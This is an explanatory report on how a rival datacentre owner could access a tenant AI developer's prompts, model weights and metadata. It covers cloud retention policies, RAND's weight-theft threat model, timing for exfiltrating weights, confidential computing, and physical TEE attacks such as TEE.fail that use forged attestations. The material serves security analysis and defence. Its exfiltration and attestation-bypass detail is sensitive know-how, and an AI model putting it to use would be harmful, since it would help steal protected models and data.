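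Amazon changed its rules on prompts several times in 2026. In early June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* ruled out human review and stated that Bedrock did not store prompts or answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. To use it on Bedrock, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could let staff review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

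Amazon had taken over the human review of prompts and answers by 1 September, when Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* records changing the setting on an account. Under the late November version of AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, may review them, and doesn't share them with Anthropic. Anthropic requires the human review as a condition of access to these models. Customers can still use many other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, without Amazon keeping anything.

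Amazon's documents differ slightly on how much its staff may read. *Data retention* allows for review of any request to the Fable models, whereas the November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. The latter describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access" apart from these exceptions. Some large customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026, after which Amazon plans to let them keep the logs in their own storage under their own keys. Until then, Amazon holds up to a month of most customers' conversations with a competitor's Fable models.

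Google's rules also depend on the model. Google Cloud keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days for Anthropic and OpenAI models that it designates "Advanced AI". These include all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Customers can't encrypt the logs with their own keys, and authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts. Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic, so both companies may have copies of the same conversation.

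Google may use the "Advanced AI" logs only to look for abuse. For other companies' models outside this category, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud also promises not to train any model on customers' data without their permission.

The terms are lighter for the only Google model on Google's list of frontier models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log conversations with this model too, but it stores the logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff don't review them for customers with a master agreement. Google therefore has more access to conversations with its rivals' most capable models than to some conversations with its own, though some of the difference comes from conditions the rivals set.

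Microsoft provides the machines for Claude in its Azure cloud, but Anthropic runs the inference and is the data processor, the company that handles prompts on the customer's behalf. Customers can ask for zero data retention for sensitive work. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's automatic safeguards could still send flagged content out of Azure for review by Anthropic staff. An answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, describes a different arrangement, in which Microsoft handles billing and the connection to customers while the model runs on services that Anthropic hosts.

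Microsoft thus plays a smaller part in handling content than Amazon or Google. But when Anthropic runs the model inside Azure, Microsoft still controls the hardware, so Anthropic depends on the same protections as any other cloud customer. Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 was to keep prompts on every platform for 30 days, or for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

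All these terms are promises about what the companies will do with content that passes through their systems. A customer can check some of them. For example, Google's Access Transparency feature, which records staff access to customer data, covers the "Advanced AI" logs. The customer receives those records, but the model's developer may not, even if it wants to know whether the owner has studied its model's conversations.

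### The people who have access

System administrators have the broadest access, because they install host software, manage accounts and investigate faults. On rented cloud machines, a hypervisor administrator manages the software layer beneath everything the tenant runs. When a tenant leases a whole site and controls the operating system, its own administrators do most of this work.

A site with hundreds of thousands of chips has frequent failures, so technicians regularly open servers and replace drives, cables and circuit boards. Encryption protects the data on a drive they take away, but they can also add or swap equipment while working on a server. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can provide full remote control of a device. Electricians, cooling engineers and manufacturers' contractors may enter the same halls, often with less vetting than permanent employees.

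Whoever installs firmware may have the access that is hardest to detect. Firmware is the low-level software built into server boards, network cards and chips, and some of it starts before the operating system does. Many servers also contain a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. A tenant's security software runs above both and may not detect a change to either. An owner can allow only a few people to update firmware, but the tenant still has to trust those people and the manufacturers that supply the code.

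### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND based its security framework on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The framework sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and sets a matching security level for each. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to withstand attacks of class 3 and below.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical attacker |
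|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group, or an insider with fewer resources but more access |
| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Foreign intelligence agency |
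| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists, for years, with state support | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

A rival owner doesn't fit into any one class. One of its technicians acting alone would be closest to the insider in class 3. If the company decided to copy a tenant's model, it could spend far more than a criminal group, and it would start with access that outside attackers have to gain. But it would lack a state's legal cover and power to intercept communications. Defences that are strong against hackers might therefore not protect a tenant from the company that maintains its servers.

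RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Several overlap with a datacentre owner's normal work, including physical access to sensitive systems, supplying equipment and services, and access to information as a vendor. RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible attacks through physical access and suppliers were, so the estimates for these routes are less certain than those for ordinary hacking. They agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

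In their 2026 update, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker but limited the original security levels to weights. They added a separate set of levels for algorithmic techniques, for which they identified 44 routes of attack. A developer might choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques. Techniques are harder to protect because researchers have to discuss their ideas to do their work.

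Developers rarely disclose which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. In 2024 RAND considered it impossible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and suggested that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

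### How quickly someone could copy the weights

The size of a frontier model gives its developer some protection, because a thief has to move all of it. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, and that a thief can use the full capacity of a 10-gigabit link:

10^12 weights × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10^12 bits

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

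With two bytes per weight, the transfer would take about 27 minutes. A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, giving the developer more time to notice. The same connection could still send about 200 answers of 1,000 words every second, because text takes up little space. RAND therefore recommends work on physical limits to the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world.

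Such a limit restricts only traffic that passes through the equipment enforcing it. The company that runs the network may be able to change that equipment's settings or route traffic around it. A rival owner also doesn't need to send the weights over the internet. It could copy them to its own servers in the same complex, if it has any there, as SpaceX does at Colossus II, or carry them out on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. The tenant might not notice, because it monitors only the machines and connections it controls.

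An owner would still have to obtain the weights in readable form, since an encrypted copy is useless without the key. A tenant can make this harder by installing its own network equipment, encrypting everything that leaves a server and stationing its own staff in the datacentre. Copying a model spread across many servers would probably also require help from several of the owner's employees, any of whom might report it. SpaceX's public summary of its contracts with Anthropic does not specify which company configures the network.

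## Technical barriers that keep an owner out

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them for use. Confidential computing extends the protection to that stage. The processor runs the tenant's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the owner's software can't read. The tenant sends the decryption key only after the hardware has proved what software is running inside.

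### From a key in the chip to readable weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to build such a system for running AI models. The protection is a chain of six steps, and the tenant has to trust somebody at each one.

The chain starts in the factory, where the chipmaker gives each processor a secret from which it derives signing keys. The chipmaker also issues certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The tenant has to trust the chipmaker not to misuse or lose any keys it retains, and the chip to keep the secret inside, but the chip's protection can fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the seed of the signing keys from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

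Next, the server starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host software never receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The owner's administrators can still start, stop or delete the virtual machine, but they see only encrypted data if they try to read its memory. This protection depends on the processor's design and on nobody tampering with the memory modules.

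The weights then have to reach the AI chip. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the processor and the AI chip encrypt everything that passes between them, and AI chips in the same server can also encrypt the traffic among themselves. The weights are readable only inside the AI chip, which blocks outside access to its memory and turns off debugging tools. The tenant now has to trust Nvidia as well as Intel or AMD.

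Before any weights arrive, the hardware produces an attestation. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, from the firmware upwards, and signs the list of fingerprints with its key. The AI chip signs a similar report about itself. These reports prove what the machine loaded, but the software could still contain flaws or a hidden function that leaks data.

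The tenant therefore has to compare the fingerprints with those of software it has already examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both companies be able to read the source code and rebuild the program to check that they get the same fingerprint. If only the owner built it, the tenant couldn't be sure the owner hadn't added a way to copy the weights. The tenant must also reject old versions with known flaws. It can do these checks itself or use an outside service. The AI developer Cohere uses one run by Intel, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

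If the reports pass, a key service sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the attested environment can open it. The environment then decrypts the weights and loads the model. Whoever runs the key service could also give the key to somebody else. Cloud companies offer convenient key services, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using one breaks the guarantee, because the cloud company could bypass the tenant's rules and decrypt the weights. The tenant can instead run the service on its own premises. This takes very little hardware, so even a developer that rents all its AI chips could do it.

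The design covers only inference. A developer that trains a model on unprotected machines in a rival's datacentre gains little by encrypting the finished weights, since the rival could have copied them during training.

### How much confidential mode slows the work

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running with the protection on and off, on one server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they also report the settings that performed badly.

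| Work | Model and settings | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 8 chips | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights; 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Inference, 4 chips | The same | About 1.5% |
| Inference, 8 chips | The same model, with answers of only 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Inference, 1 chip | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights; standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference, 1 chip | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion weights; modified software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
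| Training, 8 chips | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training, 8 chips | About 43 billion weights, of which each token uses only some | 11% |
| Training, 8 chips | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The inference figures are lost output per second, and the training figures are the extra time per step. Confidential mode barely slows the calculations. The delay comes from encrypted communication between the processor and the chips, so it depends on how often they exchange data.

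For example, each instruction that the processor sends to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test with a model of 9 billion weights, the serving software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The delay made a step about 50% longer than the 4.5 milliseconds it took without the protection. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. The delay from encryption between AI chips is harder to avoid, and it accounts for all of the slowdown in training.

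Earlier tests on Nvidia's H100 also found small slowdowns in favourable conditions. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported just under 1% added delay for a model of about 32 billion weights with inputs of around 8,000 tokens. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the gap in output stayed fairly stable as load increased, but that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

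Even a small percentage loss is expensive for a frontier developer. A 3% loss across all the compute that Anthropic paid for in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost the company about $170 million. A 13% loss, the figure measured for training, would have cost about $730 million.

Confidential mode would probably slow frontier training by more than 13%, because frontier training uses thousands of chips in many servers. Normally a network card can read an AI chip's memory directly and send the data to another server. Confidential mode blocks this on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data have to pass through the main processor in both servers. They did not measure training across servers, but the encrypted path between processor and AI chip carried only about 10 gigabytes a second, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes a second. A new standard called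 TDISP would let the network card and the AI chip exchange data directly inside the protected environment, but the tested system didn't yet support it.

A tenant can protect inference with little overhead on some current hardware, but the overhead of protecting a large training run might be too high. This is a problem because training also exposes the tenant's code and data.

### Systems already in use

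It's unclear whether Anthropic has this protection at Colossus, and SpaceX's public summary of the contracts doesn't resolve this. Nvidia's confidential mode has to be switched on, and the processor beside the AI chip has to support protected virtual machines. Asad and Grunseid used Intel processors, so their results don't directly apply to the GB200 systems at Colossus II, which combine Nvidia's AI chips with its own Grace processor.

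*Confidential Inference Systems* describes a design but doesn't show that Anthropic runs Claude this way with any supplier. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services by mid-2027 that hide users' prompts even from the developer. Such a service would also keep the model's weights encrypted whenever they are outside the protected environment.

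Amazon's cloud machines run on Nitro, a system it designed so that its staff have no way into a customer's virtual machine. Amazon's service terms include this promise, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the claims in 2023. Nitro works differently from the Intel and AMD systems. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, Nitro does not encrypt memory and gives no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. Amazon signs the attestations itself.

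Google and Microsoft offer protected virtual machines based on Intel's and AMD's processors, but each company adds its own start-up software. The Ritual post explains that customers can confirm Google signed the firmware but can't inspect its source code. Microsoft has published the code for its equivalent layer, but customers can't confirm that the running version matches it. In both clouds, customers have to trust the owner about part of the software that runs beneath their own.

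Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to examine, and a user's device sends its request only to servers that attest to running a published version. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. Publishing the software makes it harder for Apple to change it secretly, but the system was built to protect Apple's users, not a competing developer renting Apple's machines.

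### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected servers. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, so the attacker needs to open the server.

| Attack | Type of memory | Reported cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations for SGX, an older Intel system |
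| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations for Intel SGX and TDX; a signing key inside an AMD protected virtual machine |

The WireTap figures come from the Ritual post, which adds that the attack took under 45 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported the cost of Battering RAM and explained that its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. WireTap and TEE.fail, by contrast, only watch memory traffic.

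Watching encrypted traffic is useful because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer who recognises repeated patterns can gradually work out a secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to extract a signing key from an Intel processor that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They built the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also had to modify the operating system to bring the right data onto the module they were watching. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the time needed as three minutes, while the Ritual post gives about 15.

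Anyone who holds the stolen key can sign a false report that protected software is running. Chuang and colleagues used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads with no protection. They did not need to break into the AI chip. SecurityWeek reported that Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machine on the processor, so an attacker who can fake that machine can also defeat the check on the AI chip.

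Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this type, Intel in a customer notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD plans no fix. After Battering RAM, Intel did point out that some of its Xeon processors have an additional memory-encryption feature that could help, according to SecurityWeek.

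A software update can't solve the problem, because the encryption method is built into the processor. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by encrypting data differently on every write. Intel dropped that approach for servers partly because it was slow. It could also protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte now. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* (2026) still described waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

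The remedies since then mostly check where a server is. Some services now accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a scheme in which a datacentre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and a project called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm this. When the Ritual post appeared, Intel had not yet released the software for its scheme, and the witnesses had to verify processors one at a time.

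### Why an owner is the hardest case

These remedies help a customer who trusts the datacentre but worries that a stranger is pretending to be in it. A signed statement that SpaceX controls the processors doesn't help a tenant that wants to keep SpaceX out, because the tenant already knows its servers are in SpaceX's building.

Chuang and colleagues point out that chipmakers design server protection for datacentres and leave physical security to the operator. They write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." An owner has the physical access that all three attacks require. On ordinary cloud machines, it also controls the host operating system, which TEE.fail's researchers had to modify. A tenant that rents a whole site and runs its own operating system is better protected, because a technician would also have to get around that software, perhaps while a server was away for repair.

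With the signing key of just one genuine processor, an owner could imitate a protected environment and request the weights from the tenant's key service. The tenant can make this harder by accepting requests only from listed machines and removing a machine from the list when it leaves for repair. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend recording every release of a key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key service offline until an authorised server needs it.

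Some attacks don't require anyone to open a server. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables describing the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the virtual machine runs with access to its protected memory. According to the Ritual post, researchers demonstrated this attack, called BadAML, and Google's attestation did not cover the tables. A single insider with the right access might be able to use such a flaw, whereas a hardware attack in a guarded building usually needs several people.

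The risk of being exposed may deter an owner more than the encryption does. The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's system before moving to Apple. She argued that eliminating the need to trust the host was a bad goal, because no security layer is perfect, and that the technology's main use was to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customer data. In her view, a company with a multibillion-dollar cloud business would be foolish to order thefts that one whistleblower could reveal. SpaceX also has a lot of tenant revenue to lose.

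Confidential computing is still worthwhile against an owner. It stops administrators from casually reading memory, and it turns a quiet search through a server into an operation that needs equipment, planning and usually accomplices. But a determined owner could still succeed, so it alone doesn't meet the standard RAND set for the most dangerous models. RAND's two highest security levels call for protected environments that can withstand physical attacks.

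### When the rival also designs the chip

Colossus uses Nvidia's AI chips, so SpaceX would have to defeat another company's security to read a protected model. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, and Anthropic uses both. In a Google or Amazon datacentre, one competitor may therefore control the building, the host software, the AI chip and the keys that prove the chip is genuine.

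Confidential computing depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker being separate. The Ritual post considers what would happen if a government compelled both to cooperate. The cloud company could supply the encrypted data, and the chipmaker could supply the signing keys if it had kept them, as the post speculates Intel and AMD do. Neither company could defeat the system this way alone, but a cloud company that designs its own chips and holds their root keys could.

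When a datacentre's owner signs the attestation itself, the attestation is in effect a promise about its own behaviour. Google or Amazon could in principle certify altered firmware, or issue a valid certificate to a machine that isn't a protected chip. That they could do this isn't evidence that either has. The attestation would still be useful against outside hackers and most employees, who can't sign certificates.

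An AI chip may also lack a confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to attach such a chip to a protected environment on the main processor, but the data then travel to the chip unencrypted. They call this approach "not airtight". A tenant can't make up for the missing mode with its own software, because it doesn't control the chip's design.

If the owner designs its own chips, an independent company could hold the root keys or witness their creation, and the owner could publish its firmware in a form that tenants can rebuild and compare with the attested version. NCC Group's review of Nitro was a more limited outside check. These measures would not rule out a deliberate flaw in the chip's circuits, which are very difficult to inspect after manufacture. But planting one would require chip engineers to cooperate years in advance, and it would endanger the owner's sales to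 every other customer.

### Other ways to keep an owner out

A tenant can install its own servers in another company's building, as Anthropic has begun to do with leased chips. The tenant then chooses the suppliers, loads the firmware and employs the repair staff, while the building's owner controls only the doors, power, cooling and perhaps the external network. This arrangement removes most routine access to the servers, but it doesn't stop someone from entering at night. The choice of building therefore still matters, because a neutral host has less reason than a competitor to want what is on the servers.

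Locked cages, numbered seals and the tenant's own cameras can reveal that somebody has entered. Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute. It photographs each server's components before sealing the server, fits a switch that detects whether it has been opened, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when it reaches the datacentre. A tenant could demand similar checks, which would help against interposers because somebody has to install them and usually has to remove them later.

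Seals work less well at a very large site, where repairs are constant. If the owner's staff do the repairs, a broken seal usually means only that a part failed. The tenant would need to use its own technicians, or at least escort the owner's staff during each repair and inspect every replacement part. It could limit these precautions to the servers that hold keys or unencrypted weights, but in a large training run that may be most of them.

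Outside inspectors can check things that a tenant can't easily see, such as whether the owner's Grok engineers share administrator accounts with the staff who maintain Anthropic's servers. They could also compare the installed firmware with an approved version. But inspectors see only what is in place during their visit, and an owner could change the firmware the next day. Continuous attestation and the tenant's own cameras would detect some of the changes made between inspections.

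A developer gets the strongest protection by keeping its most sensitive work in its own facilities, because the datacentre owner never has the material. But that work includes training the next frontier model, which needs the large clusters that developers have to rent. A developer could more easily keep its key-management service, its best training data and its small research experiments at its own site. If it trains with a neutral host, it can also choose to serve only older or smaller models from the rival's datacentre. Any model it serves there has to be decrypted inside the rival's building, even if only within a protected chip.

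### What encryption leaves visible

Confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the AI chip but doesn't hide how hard the chip is working. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of a model with 120 billion weights, a chip in this mode drew 545 watts while handling 16 requests at once, 672 watts with 32 and 712 watts with 64. The owner would see a similar signal on its power meters, so it could still try to tell training from inference.

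The owner can also learn a lot from network traffic. *OpenPcc* (2026) lists analysis of the traffic between users and a virtual machine among the ways a cloud host can breach privacy. Even if the tenant encrypts prompts all the way to the protected environment, the owner can still see when messages arrive and roughly how long they are. To obscure this, a tenant can add dummy traffic or send answers in fixed-size pieces, but it has to pay for the extra capacity.

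Someone who attaches a device to the memory connection can see which addresses a program uses, even when the contents are encrypted. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) cites an attack called Membuster, which recovered the English words a user had looked up in a protected dictionary program. The attack would probably reveal less about a language model, because the weights mostly stay in the AI chip's own memory.

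The owner can also keep copies of encrypted files in case it later obtains the key or a way to break the encryption. This is a greater threat to customers' conversations than to model weights, which lose much of their commercial value once newer models overtake them. Conversations can include medical records or legal advice, which can stay sensitive for decades.

Unusual patterns may show what kind of work the tenant is doing. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could in principle look for sudden increases in inference to find misuse that takes a lot of computation, such as searching software for vulnerabilities. They doubt that this misuse would always stand out from ordinary use. A rival owner watching a single large tenant could more easily notice the tenant moving thousands of chips to a new kind of work.

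## Whether an owner would use what it can see

An owner that can read a tenant's weights or follow its training runs may never exploit what it sees. The best-documented precedents come from online retail, chip design and the sale of access to AI models, and none of them shows a datacentre owner using a tenant's weights, data or metadata to improve its own models.

*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), by two Stanford law students, examines the related fear that AI developers will learn from their business customers' prompts and files and then compete with those customers. Dinneen and Vagle consider the incentive strong but write that it is unclear whether, or how much, developers do this. Some of the people raising the alarm have an interest in doing so. The Information names the chief executives of Microsoft, Salesforce and Palantir, whom it describes as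 rivals of the AI providers. Microsoft is also a rival datacentre owner, so its customers and tenants could ask whether it learns from them and then competes with them.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

Copying data leaves the original in place, so the victim doesn't notice anything missing. Dinneen and Vagle think customers could almost never reliably identify misuse, because only the AI developer knows what it trained its models on. A tenant that suspected SpaceX would have to infer misuse from Grok's behaviour. If Grok suddenly improved, SpaceX might have stolen a technique, but it might also have made its own discovery, hired engineers from Anthropic, or trained on answers that Claude gives to any paying customer.

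The use of metadata is even harder to spot, because a manager who reads a tenant's power figures and brings forward Grok's next release leaves no trace on the tenant's machines. A tenant that found out might prefer a private settlement to a public dispute with a company it depends on. A tenant preparing to sell shares, however, would have to tell investors about anything serious.

A simple calculation shows how little the lack of reports should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that a particular owner has misused a tenant's information, and believes that such misuse would become public in one case out of ten. After hearing nothing, the suspicion should fall only to:

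0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

If half of all cases of misuse became public, hearing of none would lower a 20% estimate of the probability of misuse to 11%. The 20% is arbitrary, and someone who starts with a much lower figure has no reason to raise it just because misuse is hard to detect. SpaceX has rented to Anthropic only since May 2026, so there has been little time for a whistleblower or a court case to bring anything to light.

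### Amazon's use of sellers' data

Amazon runs an online marketplace for independent sellers and competes with them by selling its own goods there. To run it, Amazon has to record each seller's orders, revenue and page visits, much as a datacentre owner has to record power use and traffic. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in July 2019. In November 2020 it set out its preliminary view that Amazon's retail business had used sellers' non-public data in its commercial decisions.

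In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon staff had looked at individual sellers' figures while developing the company's own-brand products. The report drew on documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees. Amazon replied that its policy forbade this, and it opened an internal investigation. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told Congress in July 2020 that he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy.

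The EU case ended in December 2022 without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon disputed the Commission's view but made a binding commitment not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business. The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a similar rule. Dinneen and Vagle argue that companies often carry out such commitments only in part, and that regulators enforce them poorly.

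The Journal reported that Amazon employees got around an existing rule. An employee who wants a successful product benefits from a competitor's figures immediately, while any damage to the company's reputation comes later. Staff at a datacentre owner could face the same temptation even if their managers sincerely opposed misuse.

The comparison with Amazon has limits, because a retailer can see directly from sales figures which product to copy, but a developer can't work out from chip-hours how to build a better model. As a retailer, Amazon is more like a cloud company that resells a competitor's model and can see which customers are buying it.

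### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

Arm makes basic processor designs and licenses them to chipmakers, including several that compete with Nvidia. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm in September 2020, in a deal then worth $40 billion. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, filed a complaint to block the purchase.

The FTC pointed out that Arm's customers regularly shared confidential information with Arm, and argued that buying the company would give Nvidia access to its competitors' information. The FTC also expected customers to lose trust in Arm and share less, which would slow the development of new chips. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone and to invest more in them. It abandoned the purchase in February 2022, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

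The FTC's complaint is evidence of what the regulator feared, since Nvidia had not yet bought Arm and could not have misused Arm's records. But the FTC treated the loss of trust as harmful whether or not Nvidia ever looked at the information. Similarly, a developer that fears the owner of its datacentre may keep its best work elsewhere, or spend money on protection it would not need with a neutral host.

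### The 2025 report on cloud partnerships

FTC staff came closer to this question in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report drew on information the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. Staff warned that such partnerships could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that other companies lack.

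The report is good evidence that a cloud company can learn a competitor's secrets through ordinary cooperation. A developer may share confidential information willingly, because investors need some of it to value their stake and technical partners need some to make a model run well on their chips. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of misusing this information, and the report does not establish that any of them used it to train a competing model. The report does not cover SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, which came more than a year later.

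### How AI developers guard against one another

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its business could suffer if its suppliers, the major cloud providers, favoured their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. Press accounts describe a fear of favouritism, not of spying. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't an accusation.

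Anthropic depends heavily on cloud providers to sell its models. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, and that cloud providers accounted for 48% in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI took more drastic action after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explains that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

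OpenAI based its distrust on two earlier episodes. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, a practice he called an industry standard.

The closest evidence about SpaceX's own conduct is that xAI used answers from the models of OpenAI, a competitor, to build Grok. This falls well short of showing that SpaceX would copy a tenant's weights. OpenAI's models give answers to customers, so xAI did not need privileged access to OpenAI's machines. OpenAI also had a commercial and personal quarrel with Musk, who had sued it.

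Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy.

OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that also covers Astra, its most advanced model. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the contract includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their answers. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies have revealed almost nothing about these protections.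 It repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its flotation and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a datacentre customer, but neither is confirmed.

Anthropic has also cut off companies that it saw as a competitive threat. According to AI Central, it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a programming tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later it withdrew OpenAI's access after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking. Yet on the day OpenAI announced its break with Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

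In all these disputes, the company that feared misuse ran the service. It could cut off the other side, and Anthropic had noticed what OpenAI's employees were doing. A datacentre tenant is in the opposite position, because the company it might suspect operates the building and keeps many of the records that could reveal misuse.

### When misuse would pay

In purely financial terms, misuse pays an owner if

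G > p × L

where G is the gain from the information, p is the probability that the tenant finds out, and L is what the owner loses if it does. Dinneen and Vagle apply the same reasoning to contracts, which fail to deter a company that expects to gain more from a breach than it will have to pay.

Suppose that the chance of detection is 10% and that SpaceX would lose a year of Anthropic's full rent of about $3.1 billion a month. Misuse would pay only if the gain exceeded:

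0.10 × 12 × $3.1 billion ≈ $3.7 billion

If SpaceX could re-let the site at the same rent after three months, the bar would be much lower:

0.10 × 3 × $3.1 billion ≈ $0.9 billion

Musk's account of the market supports the lower figure. According to Asianet Newsable, he told investors that "we could rent out our compute several times over" and that customers were renewing at higher prices. If the chips sat unrented for three months, a new tenant paying 20% more than Anthropic would make up the lost rent in 15 months. SpaceX could also use the chips itself, since Musk expects that Grok Bot, its workplace assistant, could eventually need most of the company's compute.

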